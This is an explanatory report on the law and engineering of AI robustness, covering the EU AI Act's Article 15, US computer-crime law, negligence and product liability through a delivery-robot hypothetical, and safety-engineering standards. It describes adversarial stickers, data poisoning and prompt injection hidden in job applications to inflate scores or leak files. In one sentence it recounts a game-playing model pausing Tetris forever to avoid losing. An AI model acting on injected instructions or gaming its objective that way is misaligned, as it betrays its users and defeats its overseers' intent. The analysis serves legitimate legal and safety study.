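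These models need an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and high-risk systems need an "appropriate" one, but the two words seem to mean the same thing. The French text has *approprié* for both, the German *angemessen*, the Spanish *adecuado* and the Italian *adeguato*. EU laws are equally authentic in all the official languages, so an argument that works only in English is weak. A recital also uses both English words in a single sentence about the same security measures. Nolte and colleagues do see some sense in reading "adequate" as a lower standard, since it is harder to specify the risks of a model with many possible uses.

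A more serious difference is that the Act does not explicitly require general-purpose models to be robust to accidents such as distribution shift. Nolte and colleagues suggest this may be a result of difficult political negotiations, because the 2021 draft did not cover these models.

Suppose a recruitment company builds a high-risk system on one of these models, and the model turns out to be worse at assessing CVs from a country that was rare in its training data. Article 15 requires the company to address this, though it may be unable to retrain the model, and the model's developer has no matching duty. Developers of models with systemic risk do have to assess and reduce such risks, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that these can include performance failures. However, unfair scores for one group of applicants at one company would probably not be serious enough to count.

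### One standard or many?

Nolte and colleagues leave many of these problems for standards and guidelines to solve. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can solve them for robustness, because the right test depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some good videos. A program that detects shoplifters may be acceptable with more false alarms if it catches most thieves. The changes that matter also depend on the type of data. Images can be blurred or affected by the weather, while text can contain typing errors or unusual phrasing.

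If a standard doesn't help providers choose between tests, each provider will choose its own, and Tamponi and colleagues fear this will lead to superficial compliance. In support, they cite the Commission's formal request for the standards. According to the request, standards should cover particular uses where relevant, and should at least offer a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

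A few general standards are also quicker to write and easier to keep up to date, and they give every industry the same vocabulary. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends a small number that apply to all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. According to the report, the general standards should also be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, but Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards to be both that general and that prescriptive.

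They may be too pessimistic about that, since a general standard can prescribe a procedure even when it can't prescribe a number. Hospitals needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis program, so even a standard written just for such programs could not set one correct threshold for all hospitals. But a general standard could require providers to set thresholds using local records and to report performance at the chosen threshold. It could not specify which changes in scanners or patients to test, because that takes knowledge of radiology.

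Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards set the principles and terms, and more specific ones identify the risks in each field. The standards organisations would also keep an online collection of good methods, to which providers could add their own experience. This would help because standards can become outdated as the technology advances. But providers' contributions would be purely informational, and only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. A company that used a newer and better method from the collection might therefore have less legal protection than one that followed an old standard.

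The standards will largely determine what Article 15 means in practice, so it also matters who writes them. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's involvement could weaken the requirements. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened, because standards are under copyright and not freely available. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced in November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to address the lack of openness in how the standards organisations work on AI.

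### Where things stand in December 2026

Article 15 does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect for the first group of high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the date. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the EU had separated the amendment from a larger package of digital laws to pass it in time. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, lists the new dates in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

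| High-risk systems | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in an area listed in Annex III | Software that scores job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by product safety laws listed in Annex I | An X-ray program sold as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The standards are also late. They were originally due by 30 April 2025, and Schnitzer and colleagues still described them as unfinished in September 2026. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, followed in October. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It brings none for Article 15, so compliance does not show a buyer that a system is robust or secure. No other harmonised standard existed yet, so no provider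 could use one to claim a presumption of conformity for robustness or cybersecurity.

Vendors may also cite ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI systems. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) reports that the standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement and addresses data poisoning and prompt injection. Both attacks are relevant to Article 15(5), and following the standard may be good practice. But a European standard becomes a harmonised one only when the Commission publishes its reference for that purpose. ETSI EN 304 223 came out in January 2026, nine months before the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, so its publication alone gave providers no presumption of conformity.

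The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 15. These are separate from the guidance on classifying high-risk systems, which Lewis Silkin mentions. That guidance can help a company find out whether Article 15 applies to its product, but not how robust the product has to be.

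## Who is responsible when a model is fooled or meets conditions it was not trained for?

Article 15 of the AI Act concerns how companies build high-risk systems. After a system hurts someone, lawyers mostly turn to computer crime law, negligence and product liability. Much of that law predates the research on adversarial examples, so a case can depend on how the lawyers describe the technical facts.

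Suppose a manufacturer sells delivery robots to a courier firm in a city with cold winters. The robots travel on pavements and must stop at signs where a cycle path crosses. In October, someone prints a sticker designed to make the robots misread a stop sign and puts it on one. A robot takes the sign for a street name, rolls onto the path and breaks a cyclist's wrist. In January, wet snow covers part of the same sign, and another robot makes the same mistake and breaks a second cyclist's wrist. The two cases raise different legal arguments, even though the error and the injury are the same.

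### Weaknesses that a patch may not remove

In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford University programme on technology and governance held a workshop for machine learning researchers, security specialists, lawyers and officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the participants' conclusions.

A programmer can often correct an ordinary software vulnerability and send everyone the new version. A model's weaknesses come from the interaction between its training data and the training algorithm, so developers often can't predict them before training or test every possible input afterwards. Retraining is the closest equivalent to a patch, but it can be expensive or infeasible, and it may introduce new weaknesses.

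The manufacturer could instead change the system around the model, for example by giving the robots a map of the stop signs, so that they stop at the cycle path whatever the model detects. The model would still misread the sticker, but the mistake would no longer put anyone in danger. Security specialists call this mitigation, as opposed to remediation, which removes the vulnerability by patching the system or taking it out of service. If the courier firm's contract only requires the manufacturer to "patch all known vulnerabilities", it may require a patch to the model that is impossible to make, without requiring the map.

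Some weaknesses are short-lived because companies keep retraining their models or adjust separate copies for different places. By the time the cyclist's lawyer asks to examine the model, the manufacturer may have replaced it several times. The lawyer should therefore ask the manufacturer straight away to preserve the version that was running, its thresholds and the camera images.

People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues give the example of wearing sunglasses, which makes facial recognition harder but is hardly an attack. They define a vulnerability as conditions that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. For the robots, somebody has to specify in a threat model what they should withstand.

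The difficulty of patching also complicates the usual way of disclosing vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds one normally tells the vendor privately, and both keep it secret until a patch is ready. One workshop participant argued that if no patch is coming, secrecy becomes more valuable, because publication would only help attackers. Another argued that users should know so they can protect themselves. The workshop reached no consensus. The second argument seems stronger for the robots, because the courier firm, if warned, could send them by another route, and the manufacturer can warn its customers without publishing the sticker's pattern.

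The workshop took place before ChatGPT's release, when Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model in the US national vulnerability database. The distinction between removing a weakness and limiting its damage still applies to newer systems, as David C's advice on prompt injection shows.

### Is a deceptive input unlawful access to a computer?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command". The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

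*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a case much like the sticker. The founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, one of the competitor's cars misses a sign, and someone is injured. A prosecutor could argue that the founder used the sign to transmit information to the car. Courts have read "transmission" broadly when public safety was at risk, and one applied it to a man who jammed a police radio system.

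The founder's lawyer could reply that the founder never got past any security measure, and that changing the scenery in front of a camera is nothing like sending code. In an earlier case, a man found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but would not apply the CFAA, because the man had not circumvented any security.

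Calo and colleagues also worry about how far a conviction could extend the law. Wearing make-up that confuses facial recognition is technically similar to defacing the sign. If the sticker counts as hacking, the make-up might too, at least when the camera belongs to a government agency at an airport. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so it's unclear whether someone who defaces a sign has attempted to attack every car that passes.

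Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the provision on access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as folders, that are off limits to them. Van Buren had not done so, because he was allowed into the database, even though his motive was improper.

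The ruling makes it hard to call the sticker unlawful access, because whoever put it up never entered any part of the robot's computer or obtained information from it. But Van Buren's case did not involve the separate provision on damage, so the prosecutor could still try a charge under that provision.

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) correctly predicted that the Court would take the narrow view, and worked out what each provision would then mean for different attacks. They assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user of a paid online service.

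| Attack | Unlawful access, on the narrow view? | Unlawful damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an input that the model gets wrong | No | No |
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | No | No |
| Making a model do a different task, such as solving the puzzles that keep out spam accounts | No | Yes |
| Tampering with the training data | No | Yes |
| Exploiting an ordinary flaw in the software beneath the model | Yes | Yes |

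The sticker belongs in the first row. Siva Kumar and colleagues think a model that gives a wrong answer is not damaged, because nothing in the system has been corrupted or deleted. Their third row is hard to reconcile with this, since an attacker who makes a model do a different task also only sends it unusual inputs. A court that found damage in the third row might also find it in the first. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research (2025)* still describes how the CFAA applies to attacks on AI as a significant open question.

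Lawyers also disagree about whether prompt injection can be a computer crime. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers it a stretch to call someone a hacker for talking a chatbot into an answer that its developer wanted to block. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds a gap in the law when an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, because on a strict reading of *Van Buren* nobody exceeds their authorized access. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that manipulating an AI system can be a computer crime.

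Some of this disagreement may come from treating all prompt injection alike. A job applicant whose hidden sentence raises his own score has obtained no information. If the sentence makes the software email him other candidates' files, he has obtained information he could not access himself, which looks much more like the closed folder in *Van Buren*. A lawyer therefore needs to know what the attacker wrote, what the system could access and what it sent back.

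Researchers who test these systems face legal risk because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exception for research. Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

The debate about hacking matters less to the injured cyclist than it seems to. It affects what the person who placed the sticker can be charged with, but the CFAA creates no liability for making a vulnerable product. A ruling that the sticker wasn't hacking also does little to help the manufacturer, which may still have owed the cyclist reasonable care. In the January accident there is no attacker, so the second cyclist has to bring a claim against the manufacturer or the courier firm.

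### Was the failure foreseeable?

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them harm. Whether the harm was foreseeable affects several of these steps, and "foreseeable" can mean two very different things when applied to a machine learning model.

The manufacturer's engineers can be confident that their model will misread some signs, and that partly covered signs are among the most likely to be misread. They usually can't know that it will misread this sign with this much snow on it. If the cyclist has to prove that the company could foresee the exact input, she will almost certainly lose, since nobody can test every input in advance. If she only has to prove that some failure of this kind was likely, she should be able to do so easily. The two sides will then argue over what the company should have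 done about that risk.

Common-law courts have generally preferred something like the broader reading. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while a boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held it was enough that a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the cyclist would need to show that a robot might foreseeably miss a sign and hit somebody.

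Lawyers can still argue about how to describe the kind of accident. The cyclist will say that a robot failed to stop at a sign, while the manufacturer will say that a robot responded to a specially engineered pattern. A narrow description helps the manufacturer little when the sign is covered in snow in January, because everyone in the city expects snow. *AI for Lawyers* (2024) points out that training data should represent the situations a model is meant for. A manufacturer that sells robots to a snowy city and argues that it had no pictures of snowy signs is therefore closer to admitting fault than to excusing it.

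The October case is harder. A stranger's deliberate act can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and an injury, but it usually doesn't if the risk of such an act was the reason the company had to take care. A lawyer should find out whether anyone had published an attack on this model or a similar one, and whether outsiders could get hold of a robot to practise on. It would also help if engineers tested the robots on a copy of the sign with ordinary stickers on it, such as a band's logo. If the robots misread that sign nearly as often as the attacker's, the attacker's skill had little to do with the accident, and the case is much more like the one about snow, because people often put stickers on signs.

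Foreseeability also changes with time. After the October accident, the companies know that this sticker fools the robots, so a second accident with the same sticker would be foreseeable even on the narrow reading. The prospect of gaining such knowledge might tempt a company not to investigate, and Musser and colleagues report that companies may prefer not to learn about weaknesses in their AI systems. That is a dangerous legal strategy, because courts also ask what a defendant ought to have known.

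### What reasonable care would have required

To show that the company should have prevented the collision, the cyclist has to point to a precaution that was available, affordable and likely to have worked. An expert witness can truthfully say that researchers described adversarial examples in 2013. That helps to prove the failure was foreseeable, but it doesn't identify anything the company should have done differently.

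A well-known guide to negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Courts seldom have real figures for the formula, but invented ones show how it works.

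Suppose snow would cause one collision every two years, stickers would cause one every 50 years, and each collision costs €40,000. The expected loss is €20,000 a year from snow and €800 a year from stickers. A map of the stop signs costs €10,000 a year and would prevent both kinds of collision. Snow alone justifies that cost, although leaving the map out would look reasonable if stickers were the only risk. With the map, the robot would also have stopped in October. The first cyclist's lawyer should therefore ask what precautions the companies needed for ordinary weather, even though an attack injured her client.

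The cost of a precaution can also depend on when a company takes it. Musser and colleagues note that many machine learning libraries, the ready-made code that developers build on, process images by default in a way that is open to attack. Developers can easily choose a safer method at the start, but switching later may require substantial retraining. A manufacturer may truthfully testify that the change would now be very expensive, but the cyclist's lawyer should ask what it would have cost when the engineers chose the method.

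The opposite error is to argue that the company had no duty to do anything because nobody knows how to make a model immune to stickers. Even without a fix for the model, the company could have used a map, added another sensor, lowered the robots' speed near cycle paths or kept them indoors when it snowed. The word "defence" adds to the confusion, because machine learning researchers use it to mean a technique that makes a model harder to attack, while lawyers use it to mean a reason why a defendant isn't liable. An engineer who writes "there is no known defence to this attack" means that the model will stay vulnerable. That sentence may well hurt the company in court, because it shows that the company knew about the risk and still put the robots on the street.

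### Is the product defective?

In the European Union, the cyclists may not need to prove that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It expressly treats software as a product, and that includes AI systems, so the maker of the robot's sign-reading software could be liable along with the maker of the robot. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

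A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, any ability it has to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Those requirements may in some cases include Article 15 of the AI Act.

Whether the robot in the snow was defective depends on what the public is entitled to expect from a machine sold for use on these streets. A "do not use in snow" warning in the manual may help the manufacturer a little, but according to the Directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In the case of the robot and the sticker, the cyclist can argue that people expect a robot not to roll into traffic because of one damaged sign, since signs also get dirty, fade and fall down. She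 doesn't have to argue that the public expects a model nobody can fool.

If the robot is defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the cyclist by blaming the person with the sticker. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer may be able to recover money later from the person with the sticker, if it can identify them. The liability rule doesn't make the sticker proof of a defect. The cyclist still has to prove that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer can argue that no reasonable person expects a product to survive every kind of sabotage.

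Manufacturers also have a legal defence if they can prove that, given what anyone knew at the time, the defect could not be discovered. The Directive's test is whether the defect was discoverable. Using the best methods available is not enough, though engineers may assume it is because that is roughly what they mean by "state of the art". Adversarial examples are a well documented weakness that nobody can fully remove. The manufacturer could reply that nobody could have discovered this particular sticker. That reply seems weak, because the defect is in the robot and the sticker only exposed it, but courts will have to settle the point. Member states can also exclude this defence in some circumstances.

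The relevant time may extend beyond the sale if the manufacturer can still update the robots, because it keeps some control over them. It can then be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that sold a robot in January can't rely only on what was known then if somebody published a working attack in March and the accident happened in October. An update that added the map might be enough, even if it didn't repair the model.

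The Directive also makes it easier to deal with the difficulty of proving what happened inside a model. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. A company that has overwritten the October version of its model could face this presumption because it can no longer produce that version. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

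People can claim compensation under the Directive for injury and for damage to their own property or data, but companies can't claim for lost business. A restaurant that lost a day's orders because the robots stood still in the snow would have to rely on its contract. The courier firm isn't normally liable under the Directive unless it substantially modified the robots, so a claim that it should have kept them indoors would fall under national negligence law.

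A US product liability case shows how a jury may divide responsibility when people use a system outside the conditions it was built for. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had reached for his phone when the car ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere. Jurors don't give reasons, so it is uncertain how much this argument influenced them, and the verdict doesn't bind other courts. Still, the verdict suggests that a manufacturer should consider enforcing the limits of its system rather than just describing them in a manual.

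### The case for leaving the law alone

The 2022 workshop did not call for a new liability law for attacks on AI, and it advised against amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to cover them. Musser and colleagues argue that most harmful attacks are probably crimes already. Someone who causes a crash by taping a stop sign could be prosecuted for endangerment, and someone who manipulates a model for money could be prosecuted for wire fraud. A special crime of "AI hacking" might also cover people who wear sunglasses, because sunglasses can confuse facial recognition. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that a narrow CFAA may improve security, because companies that can't threaten testers with prosecution have more reason to protect their systems.

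The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive business practices, and Musser and colleagues think it could bring a case against a company that advertises a model as robust despite foreseeable vulnerabilities. As of 2023, they knew of no case brought on these grounds, and they considered the FTC's authority over companies' security uncertain. Calo and colleagues want clearer rules, including an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for research on AI resilience. They also suggest that the FTC treat a product that is too easy to trick as unfair to consumers, whether or not tricking it counts as hacking.

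The workshop's position is convincing for the two cyclists, because negligence and product liability rest on broad standards such as reasonable care, which courts have applied to new machines before. It is less convincing for people who lose only money. In the US, a rule against recovering purely financial losses often blocks negligence claims, and software contracts commonly disclaim responsibility. Musser and colleagues concede that courts had decided almost no cybersecurity cases on their merits, which left even the standards for ordinary software unclear. A company deciding whether its robots need a map of the stop signs therefore has general principles, but few rulings that show how a court would apply them.

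## How do safety engineers understand the same failures?

Lawyers mostly get involved with the courier firm's robots after someone is hurt, but safety engineers have to decide beforehand whether the robots should go out on the pavement at all. Their methods have worked very well for older technology. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), at the 2022 level of risk on commercial jets, someone who flew every day could expect to wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident. But those methods rely on assumptions that often don't hold for machine learning models.

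### How an engineer would approach the robot

Engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and look for hazards, meaning states of a system that can lead to that harm. One hazard for the robot is moving onto the cycle path without stopping first. This doesn't always cause an accident, because there may be no cyclist on the path.

Engineers trace the links between hazards and their causes in two directions. In a forward analysis, they start with a possible mistake, such as the model taking a stop sign for a street name, and work out which hazards could follow. In a backward analysis, they start with the hazard and list whatever could produce it, including worn brakes, a software bug and a sign that has fallen over. Neither method is certain to find everything, according to *Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook from Carnegie Mellon University.

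The risk of a hazard combines how often harm would occur with how severe it would be. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. The tolerable level differs between uses, so the same aircraft can be safe enough for the military but not for an airline. Many standards express the requirement as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, where a higher level requires a lower failure rate. The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for the electronic flight controls of an aircraft.

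If one part can't meet its target, engineers can add a second part that does the same job (redundancy) or a safeguard that keeps a failure from causing harm. The textbook chapter borrows an example from safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises may make the tank safer, even with thinner walls. Making the sign-reading model more accurate is like thickening the walls, while using the map of stop signs is like adding the valve.

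The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the robots are acceptably safe on this city's pavements, at walking pace, from April to October. It would depend on smaller claims, for example that the map is up to date and that the brakes work in the rain, each with its own evidence. If the firm wanted to run the robots in January, it would need a new argument. A regulator can challenge the weakest claim. Critics object that deciding how much evidence is enough takes judgment, that reviewers tend to accept what they are shown, and that readers can mistake a safety case for a proof.

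### What changes when a component is learned

A conventional braking program has a written specification, such as "apply the brakes within a tenth of a second of a stop command", and testers can check the program against it. Nobody can write a similar specification for what a stop sign looks like in every possible image. The National Academies treat the training examples as the specification of a learned component, and note that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A model can also fit its examples by using a shortcut. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

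Failure rates also mean something different for a model. Brake pads wear out at unpredictable moments, but the average over thousands of pads is fairly stable. A model doesn't wear out, and if its parameters stay fixed, it will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, in every robot running that version. Its failure rate therefore mostly describes how often robots encounter inputs that the model gets wrong, and that rate can change even when nothing in the robot has changed. Engineers call these repeatable failures systematic, and they know them well from software bugs. They control bugs largely by checking programs against their specifications, which they can't fully do for a model.

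Engineers also rely on things behaving smoothly between the points they test. A shelf that holds 10 kilograms in one test and 20 in another will also hold 15. Learned components need a similar assumption, that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Adversarial examples show that this assumption can fail. By the end of 2024, researchers had not raised accuracy far above 70% on a well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images.

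For some models, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer for a given image. But these methods do not scale to large networks, and the National Academies note that small pixel changes often can't represent a change in the weather. Checking each image while the robot is moving would also be slow, since according to *Safety* one check often takes as much computation as running the model several thousand times. Engineers therefore depend heavily on testing.

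### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the engineers show the robot 3,000 stop signs and it stops at every one. If it really missed one sign in 1,000, its chance of passing each test would be 0.999, and its chance of passing all 3,000 would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%.

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
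| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a run with no failures would occur at most about one time in 20. A quick way to estimate the upper limit after such a run is to divide three by the number of tests.

The result holds only if the tests are independent, and 30 pictures of each of 100 signs aren't 3,000 independent tests. If the robot tends to get all the pictures of one sign right or all of them wrong, the engineers have closer to 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3%.

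The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose the robot never misses a clean sign but misses 5% of snowy ones, and the engineers tested it in July. If snow covers a fifth of the signs in January, the robot will miss 1% of all signs, ten times the limit the engineers calculated. An attacker can also make real use differ from the tests by finding a sticker that makes the robot miss signs and using it repeatedly, however rare such patterns are in ordinary traffic.

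Strict targets make testing alone impractical. The National Academies give an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. To show by testing that a system meets this rate, engineers would have to run about three billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

The National Academies contrast this baseline with 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a figure from a 2019 paper. The gap is real, but ImageNet accuracy is measured per photograph, while safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour for equipment that runs continuously. A robot that photographs a sign 20 times as it approaches can recover from one bad picture, but not from snow that spoils all 20. The strictest targets are also meant for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, so a slow delivery robot may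 not need them.

### Two detectors

Since no single model can meet a very strict target, an obvious remedy is to fit two detectors and have the robot stop if either detects a sign. If each misses one sign in 1,000, the first will miss 1,000 out of a million. If the second fails independently, it will miss one in 1,000 of those, leaving one sign that both miss.

But suppose the second detector also misses half of the signs that the first one misses. Then both miss the same 500 signs out of a million, or one in 2,000. Adding the second detector has only halved the failure rate, and an engineer who multiplied the two detectors' failure rates would have underestimated the combined rate by a factor of 500.

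Learned detectors often share weaknesses. Developers may train two detectors on the same pictures, the same snow can hide a sign from both, and attacks made for one model often fool others. Developers may still be tempted to multiply the two failure rates, because that takes only 3,000 tests of each detector without a failure, rather than the three million needed to show a joint rate of one in a million directly. A regulator who sees the rates multiplied in a safety case should ask for evidence that the failures are independent.

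Adding a component that works in a different way usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. The National Academies suggest radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for situations where cameras fail. Both sensors help detect obstacles but can't read a sign, so a map is a better second source for signs. Snow doesn't affect a map, although the map may be wrong after roadworks. Stopping whenever either the camera or the map indicates a sign also causes more unnecessary stops, which could be dangerous in the middle of a cycle path.

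### The conditions a machine is approved for

Engineers define in advance the conditions in which a machine may operate, and call them its operational design domain. For the robots, it might be "pavements in this city, in daylight, above freezing". This is the closest thing in engineering to a training distribution, and it is useful to lawyers and regulators because they can put it in a contract or a permit. It also makes clear that the robot shouldn't run outside those conditions.

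However, an operational design domain only lists permitted conditions, while a distribution also includes how often each one occurs. Daylight, for example, includes low winter sun, which may be rare in the training pictures. In December the robots could encounter it every afternoon and make more mistakes without leaving their domain. As the National Academies explain, training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors increase when rare cases become common.

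Approval for certain conditions also doesn't show that the training data covered them. The National Academies describe the operational domain in their summary as the domain covered by the training data, but warn in a later chapter that training data may leave gaps in it. It is safer to distinguish the operational domain from what the training data covers, and to ask the manufacturer how many training and test images came from each permitted condition.

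The robot also has to detect when it has left its domain. A thermometer can check the temperature and a satellite receiver can check the street, but checking for fog may take a camera and another learned model, which makes its own mistakes. If the engineers set that model to catch nearly every patch of fog, it will also stop robots on clear days.

New things, such as a new type of cargo bike, can also appear inside the domain. Engineers can add a novelty detector, but a model learns only the features it needs for its task, so the detector may miss an object that is new in a way the training examples never varied. Staying inside the domain also gives no protection against an attacker, who can place a sticker on a dry, sunny afternoon that is within the domain.

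### Harm without a fault

In engineering, a fault is a defect that makes a part deviate from its intended behaviour. The robot that hit the cyclist in January may not have had one. Its camera, computer and brakes all worked, and the model processed the image as its developers had built it to. The car industry has a standard for this situation, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022.

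ISO 26262, an older group of standards, covers hazards from malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where the specification is incomplete or the system doesn't perform well enough. A triggering condition, such as wet snow on a sign, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. ISO lists a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs or environments among the causes, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios, so engineers have to consider conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

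| What happens to a vehicle | How engineers classify it | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A brake sensor breaks | Fault | ISO 26262 |
| Snow covers a sign and the model misreads it | Functional insufficiency with a triggering condition | ISO 21448 |
| A driver stops paying attention because the car steers itself | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker exploits a security weakness | Cybersecurity threat | ISO/SAE 21434 |

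"Functional insufficiency" is a good translation for many failures under distribution shift. It doesn't cover all adversarial examples, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. This exclusion roughly matches the separation of robustness from cybersecurity in Article 15 of the AI Act, and it raises the same difficulty over intention. ISO 21448 covers a band's sticker that happens to confuse the model, but probably not one that someone designed to confuse it. The standard also applies only to series-production road vehicles, so the makers of a pavement robot would probably be borrowing its ideas rather than complying with it.

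Lawyers can misread the word "fault". An engineer who testifies that "there was no fault in the robot" means only that no part malfunctioned, but a lawyer may understand that nobody was to blame, or that the product was not defective. A robot with no malfunctioning part can still be legally defective, and its manufacturer can still have been negligent.

### Hazards and threats

Safety engineers and security specialists may examine the same robot and reach different conclusions because they treat causes differently. In a hazard analysis, safety engineers weigh each cause by how likely it is. They can estimate the likelihood of snow, for example, from weather records, and the snow doesn't change in response to the robot's design. In a threat analysis, security specialists consider an attacker who looks for the weakest point and will try another if engineers strengthen it.

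Probabilities are therefore much less useful against an attacker. Before October, an engineer might have estimated that a pattern able to fool the model would appear on one sign in ten million, and reasonably ignored it. But that rarity doesn't stop someone from printing the pattern on a sticker. The calculation for two detectors changes too, because even if only one failure in 1,000 is common to both, an attacker can search for the inputs that fool both.

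But the same hazard led to both accidents, so it makes sense to analyse the hazards once and then have one team look for accidental causes and another for deliberate ones. The National Academies similarly recommend including adversarial attacks in the scenarios that engineers design for.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in use. *Safety* takes the strict view that neither software nor a model can be unsafe by itself, because either can cause harm only by affecting the world, through moving a machine or influencing somebody's decision. On this view, robustness research improves reliability, which can help make a system safe but can't establish that it is.

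Many AI researchers use "AI safety" for the research field that studies how models behave. The field covers robustness and the alignment problem, which is whether a model pursues the goals its designers intended. For instance, a model that plays Tetris learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing. This is a typical AI safety problem, although it harmed nobody.

The National Academies report restricts "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. It leaves out privacy, fairness and other concerns that the public associates with AI safety, and it does not focus on chatbots. Some engineers define safety more broadly. The textbook chapter, for example, counts stress, financial loss and political polarisation as harms.

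The difference can mislead people. A developer who announces that a language model has "passed safety testing" may mean that the model refuses to help with weapons. A hospital that reads this as an engineering claim might connect the model to its drug pumps, though nobody has analysed what happens when the model gets a dose wrong. Conversely, an engineer could call a chatbot safe because it controls no machinery, and overlook what people might do with its answers.

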